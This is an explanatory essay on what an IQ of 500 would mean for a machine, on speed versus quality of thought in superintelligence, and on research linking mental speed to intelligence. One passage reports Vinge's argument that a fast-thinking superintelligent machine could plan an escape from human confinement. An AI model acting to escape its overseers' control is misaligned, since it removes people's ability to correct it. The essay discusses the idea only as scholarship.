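# Would a computer with an IQ of 500 only think faster, and could it settle what intelligence means?

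## What would an IQ of 500 mean?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's performance on a set of mental tests with other people's. Test designers set the average at 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the scale to describe machines that do not yet exist, and 500 is one of the figures they often use.

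Psychologists have defined IQ in two ways, and a score of 500 means something quite different under each. People who hear the figure tend to take it for granted and raise one of two doubts. Some say that such a machine would only do what people already do, in less time. Others say that "intelligence" is a human word for something humans recognise in one another, so no machine could determine what the word means, whatever it scored.

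### Where the figure comes from

The phrase "an IQ of 500" goes back at least to September 2013, when a reader signing as Cryptomys commented on a sceptical post about superintelligence by the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2013). Cryptomys pointed out that cheap chess programs already had ratings above 3,000, against about 2,800 for the greatest grandmasters, and asked what "a chess rating of 10000 or an IQ of 500" would mean. A chess rating of 10,000 has a meaning of sorts, because the rating formula turns any gap between two players into an expected result, and programs that no human can beat can still play each other. An IQ test has no opponents, so this answer doesn't work for an IQ of 500.

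In the newspaper article *Machines That Will Think and Feel*, the computer scientist David Gelernter (2016) wrote that once engineers can build minds with the average human IQ of 100, machines with IQs of 500 and 5,000 will follow before long. According to Notable Quotes' collection *quotations about artificial intelligence*, he conceded in a later article that nobody has the vaguest idea what an IQ of 5,000 would mean.

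Pressman's *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (2017) reports a prediction that Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, made in Barcelona that year. Son said that within thirty years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average human's, which taken literally is an IQ of 100,000. At a conference in Riyadh, Son forecast an IQ of 10,000, also in thirty years, according to IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000*. The two forecasts differ by a factor of ten, and it is hard to think of an observation that would favour one over the other. More recently Son has used a multiple without mentioning IQ. AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) reports Son's forecast that advanced AI will be 10,000 times smarter than people, which Son takes to be the gap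 between a human brain and a goldfish's. Son used the same multiple to define "artificial superintelligence" for shareholders in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBank's Son*.

### Mental age divided by actual age

The older kind of IQ, the ratio IQ, was developed for testing children. In Paris in the 1900s, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon sorted test questions by the age at which an ordinary child could answer them, which let an examiner assign any child a mental age. The German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age in 1912, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University multiplied the result by 100 in his 1916 test. A ten-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old therefore scores 120.

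On this ratio definition, an IQ of 500 means a mental age five times the actual age, as with a three-year-old who performs like an average fifteen-year-old. The score measures only how fast the child has developed, not the level the child will finally reach. A child who reached the ordinary adult level soon after turning three, and then stopped, would have had an IQ of about 500 and would grow up to be an average adult.

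The formula fails for adults because average test performance stops rising around the late teens. A forty-year-old with a ratio IQ of 500 would need a mental age of 200, which is meaningless. Terman counted every adult as sixteen, which lowers the required mental age to 80. That is just as meaningless, because no test has questions that show the average eighty-year-old to be more advanced than the average forty-year-old.

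The formula suits machines even less. Stellan Ohlsson of the University of Illinois and colleagues gave an AI system an IQ test, and it scored as well as a four-year-old, according to MIT Technology Review's *IQ Test Result* (2015). That gives the system a mental age of four, but to calculate a ratio IQ, someone would also have to decide how old the program was.

### Distance from the average

David Wechsler, an American psychologist, gave up dividing by age in the adult test he published in 1939. His replacement, the deviation IQ, is what nearly all modern tests report. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and compares each of them only with others of about the same age. The publisher then converts their raw scores into IQ points in such a way that each age group forms a bell-shaped normal curve, centred on 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread)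 of 15 points. If z is the number of standard deviations by which someone beats the average of the age group, then

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

An IQ of 500 therefore requires z = (500 − 100) / 15, or about 26.7. The normal curve assigns a frequency to every such distance:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
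| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion |
| 500 | 26.7 | 1 in 10^156 |

Among eight billion people, the highest expected score is about 195. For comparison with the last row, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

The rarity in that row comes from a curve that the test's publisher fitted, by convention, to the scores of a sample. For the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult scale, the sample was about 2,200 people, and the best of 2,200 should score a little over three standard deviations above average, near 150. There are hardly any people beyond that to fit the curve to. Extending the formula to 26.7 standard deviations therefore gives no information about what brains or computers can do. The same formula makes an IQ of −300 exactly as frequent as one of 500, though nobody takes −300 to describe a possible person.

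Lubkin (2015), in *What would an IQ of 500 or 1000 look like?*, also reasoned from the low end of the scale. Biology sets a minimum, so it is pointless to give two people near it different scores, such as 10 and 15. There may be a maximum as well, in which case the smartest of 10^30 people might be no smarter than the smartest of 10^12. Lubkin also quoted another member of the same mailing list, who made the practical objection that with so many people taking the test, some would get extreme scores by luck alone, and a test long enough to rule out luck might take weeks.

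One way to give the extrapolation some meaning is to add up genetic effects. Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* starts from the finding that thousands of places in the human genome each affect cognitive ability slightly. Improving all of them at once would, very roughly, add 100 standard deviations, for an IQ of over 1,000. Here a standard deviation measures total genetic effect, which a biologist could at least count. But the estimate assumes that effects which add up neatly among existing people would still do so far outside the observed range. The essay also grants that we cannot imagine what abilities the total would represent.

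### Why 500 is not five times 100

A score of 500 would not mean five times as much intelligence as a score of 100, though Son's multiples and the natural reaction to 500 also rest on that assumption. Temperature illustrates the mistake. Water at 100 °C is not five times as hot as water at 20 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. Measured from absolute zero, the two temperatures are 373 and 293 kelvin, a difference of 27 per cent.

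Physicists can convert Celsius to a scale that starts at absolute zero, but nobody knows what IQ score would correspond to no intelligence at all. An IQ of 0 only means a score 6.7 standard deviations below the human average. The average of 100 is also arbitrary. Had Wechsler set it at 1,000 and kept the 15-point spread, the machine with an IQ of 500 would score 1,400, and dividing the scores would make it seem 1.4 times as intelligent as an average person. Had he set it at zero, the machine would score 400 and the ratio would be undefined. IQ points may not be evenly spaced either. A degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on the thermometer, but an IQ point is based on how people rank against one another, so the step from 100 to 115 need not involve the same gain in ability as the step from 145 to 160.

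A forum argument, *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, shows how easily people make mistakes here. It began with a remark by the historian Richard Carrier about people "ten times smarter" than himself. One participant took this to mean ten times the IQ score, insisted that zero IQ meant zero intellect, and cited a woman with a recorded IQ of 230 to show how high the scale goes. Scores of that size almost certainly come from the ratio formula applied to a child. On the deviation scale, 230 would be rarer than one in 10^17. Others in the thread proposed that "ten times smarter" should mean moving from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent, or multiplying the logarithm of the odds by ten (a leap from the top tenth of people to about one person in 3 billion), or just "a lot". "A lot" is probably the fairest reading of Gelernter and Son too. If so, they are using the figure to express a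 conviction that machines will go far beyond people, and calculating with the figure can't resolve either doubt about that conviction.

### IQ scores for AI models

Existing AI systems have been given IQ scores. A single score is justified for people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in schoolchildren's performance across subjects, and later researchers found it among mental tests of nearly every kind, including vocabulary, mental arithmetic, puzzles with shapes and, more weakly, simple reaction speed. The general factor, or g, is the statistical factor that captures how far the scores rise and fall together, and a full IQ test gives a good estimate of where a person stands on it. But g summarises differences between people and has to be calculated from a population's scores. Researchers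 dispute whether it extends to anything other than humans.

The best-known scores for machines come from TrackingAI, a website that gives models the public test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes the procedure. The test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that accept images get the pictures, and the others get a description in words. If a model refuses a question, TrackingAI may ask it up to ten times and scores the latest answer. Because the puzzles are on the internet and may be in the models' training data, the site also runs a private test that it has never published. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 136 on the public test but 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that by July 2026 versions of GPT-5.6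 had reached 136 on the private test, the first models to pass 130 there, and that Claude 5 Fable had scored 130.

A third score near 136, for GPT-5.5 in May 2026, came from benchmark results rather than an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes the site that calculated it, AI IQ. Its founder, Ryan Shea, uses hand-calibrated curves to convert results from 12 benchmarks in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge into "implied IQs", then averages them. The charts make progress easy to follow, as users have said, and show the best score rising about 60 points in 30 months. But the scores are tied to the human IQ scale only by Shea's judgement of how hard each benchmark is.

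Scores also vary widely with the format of the questions. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) lists TrackingAI's results for April 2026, in which Claude-4.6 Opus scored 130 when it got the puzzles in words and 82 when it got them in pictures. GPT 5.4 Pro scored 73 in words and 145 in pictures, which tied it for first place. If a person's scores on two versions of one test differed by 72 points, the examiner would probably suspect a fault in the testing.

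Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare such testing to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: a number may appear, but the robot has no pulse. Their technical point concerns measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if people or machines with the same level of the underlying trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to:

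P(score | trait level, group) = P(score | trait level)

Suppose vocabulary questions reveal reasoning ability in people, because people learn words partly by working out what they mean, but a model answers the same questions correctly because it has processed most of the text on the internet. Then a person and a model with equal vocabulary scores would differ in reasoning ability, and the equation would fail. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this failure with a personality questionnaire, so their example doesn't show how badly intelligence tests fare. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also concludes that the same test does not measure the same property in people and in models. Its evidence comes partly from personality research, but it also includes a finding closer to IQ, that leading reasoning models matched human accuracy on a test while often relying on shortcut rules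 its designers had not intended.

Wechsler's own test provides more direct evidence. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the adult scale to six models of the GPT-4 generation and had clinical psychologists score the answers. Several models reached the maximum score of 150 on working memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension but 81 on perceptual reasoning, where the other five models fell below the first human percentile. Hardly anyone has a 64-point gap between those two abilities, so the correlations that justify a single score for people did not hold for these models. These models are now old, and GPT-5.6 does equally well with and without pictures on TrackingAI's private test, so this gap may have closed in the most advanced models.

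The same team built a replacement, the AIQ Benchmark, whose questions go far past human limits. Its longest sequence has 1,600 items, while Wechsler examiners read out at most nine digits to remember. The AIQ ranks models against one another, so a high score cannot be read as a human IQ. The Wechsler scale has an index for speed, but its subtests require a hand and a pencil. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had to leave them out, so the models received no score for how fast they think.

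## What is the difference between thinking faster and thinking better?

A person's speed counts towards their total score on the Wechsler scale. People who say that a superintelligent machine "would only think faster" treat speed as separate, as if a machine could have any amount of it without thinking any better. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, compares thinking faster and thinking better with two ways a baker can improve, which are making a cake in less time and making a better cake. The two improvements are harder to tell apart in thinking, because someone who thinks faster also gets further before a deadline.

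### From ultraintelligence to three kinds of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine might do that by doing human work much faster or by doing work that no human could do, and Good did not separate the two. He suspected that the line between calculation and imagination was blurred. In chess, computers had the advantage in speed and accuracy, and people in imagination. But ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine that only calculated might seem imaginative even to its own programmer.

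Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, separated thinking faster from thinking better. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was arguing that people could not keep a superintelligent machine locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years to plan an escape while they considered a single request. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a human-level mind running faster. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be, and used a dog as an example: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

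Vinge also thought that most speculation about superintelligence described only the weak kind. If so, people who doubt that a machine with an IQ of 500 would be more than a fast human are responding to the way enthusiasts themselves have described superintelligence.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) made a similar distinction between two kinds of runaway progress. In a "speed explosion", AI systems of human-level intelligence design computer chips, and their speed doubles after every two years of work as they experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. This argument doesn't require the systems to become any more intelligent. In an "intelligence explosion", which was Good's idea, each generation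 of machines designs a more intelligent one, and this could happen even if the machines' processing speed stayed constant.

Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent, but thinks they would work well together. Suppose each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent. Ten generations would take just under four years and produce machines 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. "2.6 times as intelligent" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, which IQ does not have, and Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that a suitable measure exists. He also assumes, without argument, that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence.

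The most widely used terms come from another philosopher, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", with "much" meaning several factors of ten. The simplest example would be a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is an Einstein, the planet would have about 700,000 Einsteins alive at once.

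A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom concedes that this notion is murky, since nobody has met such a mind, so he illustrates it with minds that lack common human abilities. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, yet they have no complex language and make few plans. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, though the rest of their thinking is normal. Bostrom infers from such cases that human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as on the amount of processing. Humans may therefore lack the circuits for other useful talents, just as dogs lack those for grammar.

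A speed superintelligence would do best at long chains of steps that have to come in order, and a collective one at work that people can divide up and check piece by piece. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the other two. He gives the example of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone and an office building full of hack writers probably could not have written.

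Bostrom calls the problems a mind can solve itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes the problems it could solve by first building another kind of mind. He claims that all three kinds have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. This matters for the first doubt because a machine that began as only a fast human mind would not have to stay that way. If human researchers needed 500 years to invent a quality superintelligence, a mind working 10,000 times faster would need about 18 days, plus time for experiments.

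But Bostrom puts present-day humans in the same class only by assuming that we can eventually build some form of superintelligence. We have to assume something similar about a speed superintelligence that does only what humans can do. If no amount of human work would ever produce a better kind of mind, speeding up the work would not produce one either.

### A test with two curves

These definitions are easier to apply with a graph of P(t), the chance that a thinker solves a given kind of task within thinking time t. The curve usually climbs steeply at first and then levels off. The level it approaches as t grows is the thinker's ceiling. A thinker running s times faster does s times as much thinking in the same period, so its chance of success changes from P(t) to P(st). The curve climbs in less time but has the same ceiling, whereas a better thinker has a higher ceiling.

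Suppose Karl and Ruth work on problems of the same kind. Karl would eventually solve 60 per cent of them, and each hour takes him half of the remaining way to that ceiling. Ruth would eventually solve 90 per cent, but she needs four hours to get halfway. With t in hours, their curves are

Karl: P(t) = 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−t))

Ruth: P(t) = 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/4))

| Thinking time | Karl | Karl, 1,000 times faster | Ruth |
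|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 60% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 56% | 60% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 24 hours | 60% | 60% | 89% |
| No limit | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Karl thinks faster than Ruth, but she thinks better. At normal speed, Karl leads for a little over six hours before Ruth overtakes him. Speeding him up a thousandfold delays this by nine minutes. The faster Karl reaches 60 per cent almost at once, then makes no further progress that day.

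The graph can also show whether two thinkers differ only in speed. If the time axis is logarithmic, so that each step along it multiplies the time by ten, a speed-up shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. If no shift makes two curves match, the thinkers differ in something besides speed. Karl's and Ruth's curves cross, so no shift will make them match. In practice, an experimenter has to wait long enough to see the curves level off, and the result applies only to the kind of task tested. Ruth could, for example, be better than Karl at geometry but only faster at arithmetic.

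A group can have a higher ceiling than any of its members. Three people with Karl's ceiling, whose failures were independent, would together solve 1 − 0.4³ of the problems, or 94 per cent, provided they could recognise a right answer when one of them found it. Ruth would never solve that many. Three exact copies of Karl would get stuck on the same problems, so their ceiling would still be 60 per cent. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a single fast mind could also get variety by trying different approaches one after another. Such a mind would have a higher ceiling than Karl to begin with.

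Comparing ceilings does not always show whether one thinker is better than another or only faster. For example, a lamp might light only when 55 switches are all in the right positions, with a wiring diagram on the wall beside them. Ruth can follow the diagram, and at a minute per switch she finishes in 55 minutes. Karl cannot understand it, so he tries every combination in turn, one per second. There are 2^55 combinations, about 36,000 trillion, and trying them all would take him 1.1 billion years. Karl would eventually find the right one, so both thinkers have a ceiling of 100 per cent. Even if he worked a million times faster, he could need up to 1,100 years, and to be sure of matching Ruth he would have to work about 11 trillion times faster.

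Ruth understands the diagram, and no speed-up that anyone could build would let Karl keep up with her at lighting the lamp, though one could still insist that she is only faster. The test therefore needs a second clause, under which a thinker is also better, for practical purposes, if it succeeds where no feasible value of s would be enough for the other. What counts as feasible depends partly on engineering. A puzzle with 25 switches has 34 million settings, which would take Karl just over a year at normal speed and about nine hours at a thousand times that speed.

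### Speeding up the thinker, the world or both

Karl and Ruth work on fixed problems, but most thinkers have to deal with surroundings that change and supply them with information. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Hutter asks how a speed-up would affect an agent (anything that observes and acts) in such an environment.

The inhabitants of a simulated world could not notice that their computer had become faster, because their thoughts and their surroundings would speed up by the same factor. If they had a window onto the outside, they would see people there moving more slowly, but those people would seem no more stupid than before.

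If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action it takes. Hutter compares this to slow colleagues who suddenly start answering promptly. The agent can then make better-informed decisions if it has enough computing power to process the information, but it has less time to think about each decision.

Speeding up only the agent has the opposite effect. It can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but new information arrives more and more slowly by its own clock, as lab results would for a detective who thought a million times faster. Hutter tentatively suspects that there is a limit to what an agent can do with limited information. On the graph, the missing information would set a separate ceiling.

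He then considers two programs that give the same output for every input, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. If faster hardware doesn't make a program more intelligent, it seems that a more efficient way of computing the same answers shouldn't either. Yet programmers would normally call the faster program cleverer. Hutter leaves the question open. I think the puzzle comes partly from asking about both the programs' answers, which are identical, and the ingenuity of whoever found the faster method.

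The comparison also works only if both programs have time to finish. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and give their best answer so far, and that answer tends to improve with time. If such a program has a chance P(T) of succeeding by a deadline T, running it s times faster raises that chance to P(sT). Someone who saw only the improved answers could not tell whether an engineer had installed a faster chip or improved the program. Hutter adds that with unlimited computing power, some of these algorithms reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems, but they tend to level off below it on realistic learning problems. He concludes that it is "non-trivial" to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

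But Hutter does think the distinction means something. In the same paper, he writes that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", even if nobody can say exactly why.

### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge's dog later became part of a dispute over whether progress will run away because silicon is faster than brain tissue. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) argued that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. In people, at least, intelligence also depends on years of experience and training. At the time, Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that a higher clock speed would be enough to get them there.

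One of Yampolskiy's (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* is that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would get a higher IQ, at least as psychologists now measure it. He is right about scores. On a one-hour test made up of the problems above, Karl would get 30 per cent at normal speed and 60 per cent after the speed-up. But the gain ends at his ceiling, and a test without a time limit would show no gain. The one-hour test would also rank Karl above Ruth, who solves 50 per cent more problems than he does when neither has a time limit. Yampolskiy has shown that IQ scores mix speed with quality, which is a reason to be careful with them, but Walsh's claim was about what the dog could ever work out.

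In another reply, Yampolskiy suggests that a dog given thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game of chess, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. Some people who lack most of their brain tissue have nearly normal abilities, and patients can recover from serious brain damage, so brain structures may be more general than they look. He compares the dog's brain to Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sufficiently accelerated. He regards Walsh's argument as speculation until someone runs the experiment on an accurate simulation of a dog.

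A fast 286 can recognise speech because a programmer has already written software that works, and the chip only has to keep up with the speaker. The processor analogy assumes that the dog has something comparable for chess, which Walsh and Vinge doubt. The point about training is stronger, because a brain changes as it learns, and nobody has observed what a dog could learn in more than a dog's lifetime.

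Comparisons between species give some indirect evidence. A three-year-old child follows sentences that a twelve-year-old dog does not, with a quarter of the experience, so lack of time is not the dog's main problem. Bostrom notes that chimpanzees and dolphins remain far behind people in many abilities even after intensive training by humans. These comparisons make it very likely that the dog's curve rises much more slowly than ours. They cannot show that it levels off before the dog could play chess, so the dog may be like Karl with his 60 per cent ceiling or like Karl at the switches. For any speed-up that engineers could plausibly build, I would still bet that Walsh is right.

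### Why transistor speed is not thinking speed

Estimates of how fast a machine could think usually start with its components. According to Bostrom, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor ticks about 2 billion times a second. The ratio is 10 million, but a neuron's firing and a processor's tick do different amounts of work, so the ratio doesn't measure how much faster a computer could think than a person.

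The brain's neurons all work at the same time. Bostrom calculates that anything a person does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at each step. With nearly 100 billion neurons, it could in principle produce around 20 trillion nerve impulses a second. A processor that carried out one instruction per tick would manage 2 billion instructions a second. Counted that way, the brain is ahead by a factor of 10,000. In 1965, Good expected computers to reach pulse rates about a million times the brain's, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He allowed that more reliable components might make this unnecessary.

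In *Danger Ahead With AI*, the computer scientist Wilks (2019) finds it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence, because engineers can always get more speed by adding parallel hardware. He thinks recognising patterns requires a reliable way of indexing and retrieving memories. Bostrom would object that extra processors do little to speed up many important algorithms, because their steps must run in sequence.

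No one knows how many transistor operations it takes to do the work of one nerve impulse. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, supposes that each impulse requires 1,000 operations in sequence. A fast neuron fires 100 times a second and a transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, so a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. The supplement offers this as an illustration of what physics permits, not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would need. The 1,000 operations also leave out the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. According to the supplement, there is no known scientific consensus on that computation.

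The time a thought takes depends on the time per step and the number of steps, which depends on the program. A computer with fast transistors and a wasteful program could therefore think more slowly than a person. Vinge also mentions the possibility of a machine that equals a human in ability but takes longer over everything because its hardware is weaker than a brain. Even an exact figure for the speed-up would supply only the s in P(st), so an engineer would still need to know the curve P to say what the machine could do with it.

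## Are more intelligent people simply faster thinkers?

If clever people owed their ability to faster brains, a machine that "only" thought faster would be more intelligent in the same way. Psychologists have looked for a link between speed and intelligence for over a century and have found one, but they have had more difficulty explaining it than measuring it.

### Level and speed

In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Thorndike and colleagues (1926) objected that the test scores of their day mixed level, extent and speed. Level is how hard a task a person can do, extent is how many tasks of equal difficulty the person can do, and speed is how quickly the person does them. To keep speed out of level, they defined a task's difficulty by how few people succeed at it when everyone has enough time that more wouldn't help. Level in this sense corresponds to the ceilings of Karl's and Ruth's curves.

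They considered level the most important because an employer can make up for a lack of speed by hiring more people. If the best thinker available does ten tasks a minute and the job requires twenty, five ordinary people doing two a minute each can do the rest. But a task that is too hard for the best thinker available will not get done. They wrote that a visitor from Mars who could learn to prevent war as easily as Edward Jenner learned to prevent smallpox would be cheap at a million dollars a day.

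Thorndike and colleagues still expected level and speed to go together. Someone who can do harder tasks than another person will usually be quicker at the tasks they can both do, so a tester who rewards speed may still get a fair idea of level.

Psychologists now distinguish power tests from speed tests. A power test has no time limit, and its questions run from easy to very hard. *Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022) describes Binet and Simon's original test as a power test. In a speed test, the questions are so easy that almost everyone would get full marks with enough time, so the score depends on how many questions a person finishes. Single-digit multiplication works as a speed test because most adults know the answers by heart. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in the head took Thorndike's volunteers six or seven minutes per problem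 and required them to plan and to remember intermediate results. Many tests fall between the two types. The US Army's Alpha test of the 1910s arranged its questions largely by difficulty, but recruits had strict time limits and were told to answer as quickly as they could.

### Reaction time and inspection time

The simplest way to look for a link between speed and intelligence is to time people on a trivial task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and compare their times with their intelligence scores. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies of mental speed with 53,542 participants. The average correlation was −0.24, negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 6 per cent. For some measures, the link tended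 to be stronger when the timed task was more complex.

Reaction times include the time it takes to move a finger, a problem that measuring inspection time avoids. A person sees two lines of clearly different lengths for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers them, then takes as long as they need to say which was longer. Their inspection time is the shortest exposure at which their answers are reliably right. Across studies of more than 4,100 people in total, its correlation with IQ averaged −0.30, or −0.51 after correction for measurement error and similar distortions.

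Some early researchers hoped that inspection time measured one basic mechanism, such as the rate at which the brain samples visual input. After more than 25 years of such research, Nettelbeck (2001) concluded in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities* that inspection time captures simple processes that contribute to intelligence, but that the evidence no longer supported a single mechanism. A short inspection time therefore does not show that a person's brain runs faster overall.

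### The timing of brain responses

The strongest result in favour of speed comes from a Heidelberg University study, *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn, 2017), which tested 122 people aged 18 to 60 with an average IQ of about 99. In two sessions about eight months apart, they did simple timed tasks while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. They pressed the key under a square when a cross appeared in it, and judged whether a digit belonged to a short list they had just seen and whether two letters were the same. They took long intelligence tests in a session between those two.

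Averaged over many trials, the electrical signal shows a series of peaks after each stimulus. The early peaks, at roughly 90 to 140 milliseconds, reflect the first stages of processing, and the later ones, at roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds, reflect higher-order processes such as attention and updating memory. Reaction speed correlated at 0.43 with g, the general factor in test scores. The delay of the later peaks correlated with g at −0.89, accounting for about 80 per cent of its variation.

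That figure is far higher than any single recording would give. It comes from a statistical model that estimates what each person's recordings had in common across tasks and sessions, and treats the rest as noise. With 122 people, such estimates depend on the choice of model. A simpler version gave a correlation of −0.78, or 61 per cent of the variation, and the main model did not meet the researchers' own threshold on one of their two measures of fit. The correlation was still −0.83 when Schubert and colleagues used only the reasoning tests, so it does not arise merely because one part of the intelligence test measured processing speed. The link looks real and strong, though 80 per cent is too precise a figure for it.

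The early peaks, by contrast, came slightly later in more intelligent people, with a correlation of 0.33. If those people had faster brains in general, for instance because of better-insulated nerve fibres, all their peaks should have come sooner. The early peaks are hard to measure reliably, so the reversal may not hold up, but there was no sign of a general speed advantage. Doubling the speed of a simulated brain would halve the delay of every peak, so the more intelligent participants did not look like sped-up versions of the others.

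### Does speed cause the higher scores?

Schubert and colleagues proposed that speed could cause intelligence by helping people use working memory, the small store in which they hold and manipulate what they are thinking about. In their proposal, a brain that quickly suppresses irrelevant information can make better use of this store. Working memory matters for almost every kind of mental test, and its capacity predicts g about as well as the later peaks do. Studies of child development fit this proposal. As children get older, gains in speed appear to account for gains in working memory, which help to account for gains in reasoning.

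But a strong correlation can also arise when speed does nothing. Practised readers of a foreign language read faster than beginners and understand more, because they know more words. Making a beginner turn the pages faster would not teach the beginner any vocabulary. In the same way, some feature of the brain's organisation, Q, might make people both faster and better at reasoning. If Q is the only link between speed and intelligence, then

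correlation of speed and intelligence = (correlation of Q and speed) × (correlation of Q and intelligence)

If both correlations on the right were 0.94, the one on the left would be 0.88, almost exactly the Heidelberg result. But speeding up someone's brain without changing Q would not change their intelligence.

Genetic studies don't show which of these accounts is right. According to Sheppard and Vernon, speed and IQ are correlated largely because the genetic influences on them are correlated. Genes could produce that pattern by building a better-organised brain, or by building a faster one that reasons better because it is faster. Training studies are evidence against the second possibility, because people who practise speeded tasks get faster at them but don't improve on tests they haven't practised.

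The most direct way to find out is to make people faster and test their intelligence again. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this with nicotine absorbed through the skin (*Faster, but not smarter*, 2018). They tested each of 47 participants with both nicotine and a placebo, and neither the participants nor the testers knew which was which. With nicotine, participants reacted faster in a memory task, and the P300, a late peak in brain activity, came sooner, but the researchers found no effect on intelligence scores. A year earlier, three of the researchers had written that general intelligence was "little more than the speed of higher-order processing". After this experiment, the team concluded that the structure of the brain may explain both speed and intelligence.

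The result is less decisive than the title suggests. *Faster equals smarter?*, the conference abstract that reports the statistics, gives a p-value of 0.078 for the intelligence scores. If nicotine had no effect on them, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8 times in 100, which narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 5 in 100. The estimated effect size was 0.05, compared with 0.08 for reaction times and 0.12 for the P300. A small increase in speed might also change the scores too little for an experiment with 47 people to detect.

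An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1994) reasoned that nicotine speeds up the simple processes that go with a high IQ, so it might also raise IQ scores. They found significantly higher scores on a test of visual puzzles in a session with smoking than in one without. But people know whether they have just smoked, and regular smokers who have to go without may do worse than usual. The Heidelberg experiment dealt with the first problem by using a placebo, so it deserves more weight. Together, the two experiments make it doubtful that speed causes most of the differences in g, though it could still make a small contribution.

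### Quick on easy problems, slow on hard ones

More intelligent people can take longer to solve hard problems, which suggests that they are not simply faster thinkers. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analyzed data from 1,176 young adults who took a test of 24 visual puzzles with no time limit. Those who solved more puzzles took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72. On separate tests of simple processing speed, people with higher general intelligence (g) were faster, as in earlier research.

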